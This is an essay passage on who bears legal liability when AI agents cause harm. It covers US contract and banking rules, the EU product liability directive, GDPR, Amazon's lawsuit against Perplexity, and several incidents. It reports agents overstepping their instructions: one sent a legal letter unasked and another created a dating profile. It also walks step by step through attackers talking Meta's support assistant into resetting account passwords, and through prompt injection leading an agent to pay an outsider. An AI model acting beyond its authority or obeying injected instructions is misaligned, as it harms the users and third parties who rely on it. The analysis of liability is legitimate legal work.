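A vendor's terms can be similar. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for users outside Europe also provided the service "as is", and they capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240. A paying customer can complain to the company and may get a refund, but the contract wouldn't cover a large loss if an agent misused their bank account.

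These clauses apply only as far as the law allows, and they don't bind people who never agreed to them. For example, if an agent sends the plumber private letters that a friend wrote to the agent's owner, the MIT licence and OpenAI's liability cap don't bind the friend, who accepted neither.

### Contracts that an agent makes

Every U.S. state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

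Suppose the plumber's booking program offers a maintenance plan for $300 a year, and the owner's agent accepts. The owner can't escape the contract merely because no human read the offer. Under the law's official commentary, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results.

But Section 14 doesn't make every act of an agent binding. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person only if it was that person's act, which a court can infer from the circumstances. Ordinary contract law still applies, so the owner might avoid the plan if the plumber knew the acceptance was a mistake. Section 10 lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct them. This helps a person who mistypes an order to a shop's program, but not an owner whose own agent made the mistake.

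Someone who receives a message from an agent often can't tell that the agent exceeded its instructions. TechRadar describes a user whose OpenClaw agent wrote a legal rebuttal to his insurance company and sent it without being asked. The letter happened to work in his favor. If the agent had accepted a low settlement, the insurer would have had good reason to rely on the acceptance, since the user had set up the agent that wrote in his name.

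### Payments from a bank account

Regulation E, a US federal rule on electronic transfers, limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorized transfers from their bank accounts. If a thief steals a card or password, a consumer who reports the theft within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. A consumer who reports it later can lose up to $500, or more if they don't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows them.

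A transfer counts as unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The rule also excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or password to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. According to the official interpretation, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access is fully liable if that person exceeds their authority.

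An agent fits awkwardly into this scheme, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organization. A bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer, using the agent as a tool. If the bank instead treats the vendor as the person who made the transfer, the exclusion applies because the consumer gave the vendor access. The consumer seems likely to bear the loss either way.

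| What happened | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief copied the bank password from the owner's computer | Unauthorized, so the limits apply |
| The agent paid the real plumber twice by mistake | Not unauthorized, though the plumber should return the extra money |
| An injected instruction led the agent to pay an outsider | Unsettled, but probably the consumer's loss |

The outcome for the injected instruction is harsh on the owner, because the outsider is a thief there just as in the copied-password case. The difference is that the bank received the payment from an agent the owner had authorized. Removing the bank password from the agent's settings may not by itself change who is liable for later transfers, so an owner who suspects a compromise should also notify the bank.

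### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this date from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial later update may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Agents change so often that this could happen quickly.

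The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were slow to write them. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three member states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

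**What it covers.** European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, an official summary, limits compensation to these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally.

If a defective agent destroys a folder of family photos, the owner may have a claim. The directive's list of harms doesn't include the $400 sent to the outsider, or the disclosure of a private letter unless that disclosure causes medically recognized harm. The directive therefore covers accidents like those in Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports better than it covers data theft through prompt injection.

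The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A defect could be hard to prove in an agent that behaves differently on each run, but the directive makes it easier. The injured person can ask a court for access to the manufacturer's evidence. The court will presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If proof is excessively difficult, the court may accept that a defect was likely.

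A vendor could argue that its warnings about prompt injection told users how much safety to expect. Courts may consider how a company presents its product, including its warnings, but a company that advertises an agent for unattended work would have trouble relying on advice to watch it closely. Under the directive, an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defect, although the injured person's own fault can.

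**Free software.** The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The legislators' reason, as quoted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, was to avoid hampering innovation and research. The exclusion probably covers OpenClaw's own downloads, which are free and will come from a non-profit foundation. But supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from a privacy professionals' association.

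A company that sells a hosted version of OpenClaw can't rely on the exclusion, because it supplies the software as a business and the directive covers hosted services. Under recital 15, a company that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the free part, while the volunteers who wrote that part are not. If Tencent sold QClaw in the EU, for example, it could be liable for defects inherited from OpenClaw as well as its own. Because of the MIT licence, it would have little chance of recovering any compensation it paid from OpenClaw's developers. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person may have a claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

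Two people who lose photos to the same fault could therefore have different rights, depending on whether they downloaded OpenClaw or paid a company to run it.

### Data protection and the household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. The regulation exempts people acting for purely personal or household purposes. This probably covers someone who uses an agent to sort private mail, even though the mail contains information about friends and relatives.

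The exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means of processing personal data. A vendor is typically the controller for consumer accounts. For business accounts, it is typically a processor and the employer is the controller. A company that provides only the model for a self-hosted agent also has duties, because it receives the text sent to the model. OpenClaw's developers are normally neither controllers nor processors if they only publish code and never receive the owner's data.

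An owner who starts using an agent for work can lose the household exemption from EU data protection law without changing any setting. For example, a self-employed plumber whose OpenClaw agent reads customers' emails is a controller and needs a lawful basis and adequate security. An individual can also lose the exemption by publishing information about other people. In the *Lindqvist* case (2003), the EU's highest court refused the exemption to a Swedish woman who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page.

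The Dutch data protection authority advised organizations not to use experimental agents like OpenClaw on systems with sensitive or regulated data. According to TechRadar, the authority cited the combination of broad local access and an immature security model. Although this is not a ban, an organization that ignored the advice would find it harder to argue after a leak that its security had been adequate. The household exemption relieves private owners of the duty to keep data adequately secure, but they face the same technical risk.

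### When the user agrees and the service objects

A user may want an agent to work in an account whose provider doesn't want it there. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity tests whether the user's permission is enough. Perplexity's Comet browser has an Assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, and a similar California statute.

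On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Amazon likely to win whether or not its customers had agreed to the access. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order during the appeal. The court vacated the order on 4 August.

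The appeals court's decision depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to look for.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity.
3. Perplexity's servers return instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's own browser carries them out and communicates with Amazon.

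The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

The ruling is narrow because the court assessed only Amazon's likelihood of success on a preliminary record and left contract and tort claims open. Cooley adds that a company might still be liable under the hacking laws if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. OpenAI's Operator used a browser that ran on OpenAI's computers, so an agent on the user's own machine, such as OpenClaw, is more like Comet than Operator was. Connectors mostly avoid the problem. Google, for example, registers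 the program and issues the token, so both Google and the user have agreed to the access.

On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon was now relying on contract law. The evening before the filing, Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse and telling shoppers that unauthorized agents violated terms the shoppers had accepted.

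After September, a user's permission probably protected Perplexity from the hacking laws, on the facts before the court. That permission didn't oblige Amazon to let the agent in, and it may not protect the user. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He saw a risk on both sides, because websites need to be able to keep out hostile programs, but people can't reasonably check whether they have permission before every visit.

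### The dating profile nobody asked for

Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connect it to platforms for AI agents. In February 2026 he said he had discovered that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people. The agent was already screening possible matches. Luo said he had not explicitly told it to do this, and that the profile didn't reflect who he was.

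Several parties contributed. Luo gave a broad instruction, the model interpreted it broadly, OpenClaw ran the commands, and MoltMatch accepted a profile from an agent without making sure that the person it described wanted one. The transcript on Luo's computer might explain the agent's choice, if it was still complete.

Luo has little recourse under the liability rules. OpenClaw's MIT licence rules out most claims against the project. The EU directive didn't yet apply, would probably exclude OpenClaw, and doesn't count an unwanted profile as damage. If a dispute arose in a state that has adopted UETA, MoltMatch could argue that Luo's agent had accepted its terms for him, and his instruction to join platforms for agents would support that. Luo could reply that joining a platform for agents is different from looking for a partner, which seems right to me given the ordinary meaning of the words.

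People who don't use agents may have stronger complaints than users. The news agency AFP found at least one MoltMatch profile with photos of a Malaysian model who hadn't consented. She hadn't chosen an agent or accepted a licence, so the argument that users take the risk can't apply to her. If EU law governed her case, the person behind the profile would have trouble claiming the household exemption because the profile was so widely visible. MoltMatch would also have its own duties as a company that processes personal data.

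### Meta's support bot and the stolen accounts

In the Instagram case, the account service itself ran the agent. In March 2026 Meta announced that its AI support assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. On 31 May instructions for abusing it spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker took over an account as follows:

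1. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account owner's home town.
2. They requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. They told it to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password.

Attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant, and hijacked short account names with an alleged resale value of over half a million dollars. Meta said it had fixed the problem and was securing the affected accounts. Some victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

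The assistant was a confused deputy, because it used Meta's authority over accounts on behalf of strangers. Account owners hadn't given the assistant any permission and could not have limited what it did. They could have turned on a second login step, which the attackers said blocked the method. But Meta could have required the assistant to send the code to the address already on the account, or used ordinary software to check the request before acting on it. Either measure would have protected all its users, including those who had never thought about account security.

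The attackers are liable, but someone would have to find them. It is less clear whether Meta owes compensation. The EU directive doesn't list a lost account name or public embarrassment as damage. The GDPR may offer European victims more, because it requires controllers to secure personal data and allows compensation for non-material harm caused by a violation. A victim would still have to prove both the violation and the harm.

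### Arguments about who should bear the loss

**Users.** The user decides which accounts to connect, benefits from the agent's work and knows best what the instruction meant. If the plumber relies on an agent's promise in good faith, it seems fair for the user to keep that promise. Holding users responsible would also encourage them to grant less access. But this reasoning depends on users being able to judge the risk, and the participants in Yan's experiment approved much of the overreach they were asked about.

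**Vendors.** A company that sells an agent chooses its defaults and sees failures across many users. It can spread the cost of a rare loss over all its subscriptions, while the same loss could ruin one person. The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Nobody can bring a claim under it today. Under such a rule, the woman whose photos appeared on MoltMatch might be able to sue a company even if she couldn't identify the profile's creator.

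The objection is that a developer can't control every harness, skill and password that someone combines with its model. A provider that has to pay for an OpenClaw owner's carelessness may refuse to serve OpenClaw. Strict rules for vendors alone could also make their agents more expensive or restricted, which could push people toward free software whose authors owe them nothing. The EU directive already creates some of this difference between vendors and free software authors. I don't think that justifies making volunteers liable for code they give away, but companies that profit from hosting the code should be liable.

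**Services.** Only the mail provider or bank can enforce a limit that still holds when the agent, its harness and its owner have all failed. Google could offer a permission that only lets an agent reply to one sender, and a bank could delay an agent's first payment to a new recipient. Regulation E already makes banks bear most losses from stolen passwords, which gives them a reason to look for fraud. Making them bear losses from manipulated agents too would encourage them to develop better controls for agents.

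But a service that has to pay for the mistakes of agents it didn't choose has a good reason to block them. Amazon already does so for other reasons. According to Jones Day, Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an attempt to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising. If services were liable, it would be harder to tell whether they were blocking agents for safety or to suppress competition.

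Applying a single rule to all agent losses would therefore be less fair than asking which party controlled the safeguard that failed. By that test, a vendor should pay when someone steals the tokens it stores, and Meta should pay for what its support bot gave away. A user who turned off a clear prompt that appeared before every payment should bear more of the loss from a mistaken payment than a user who never got such a prompt. The test can be hard to apply. In Robb's dispute with Muse, for example, he gave a permission without understanding what it covered.
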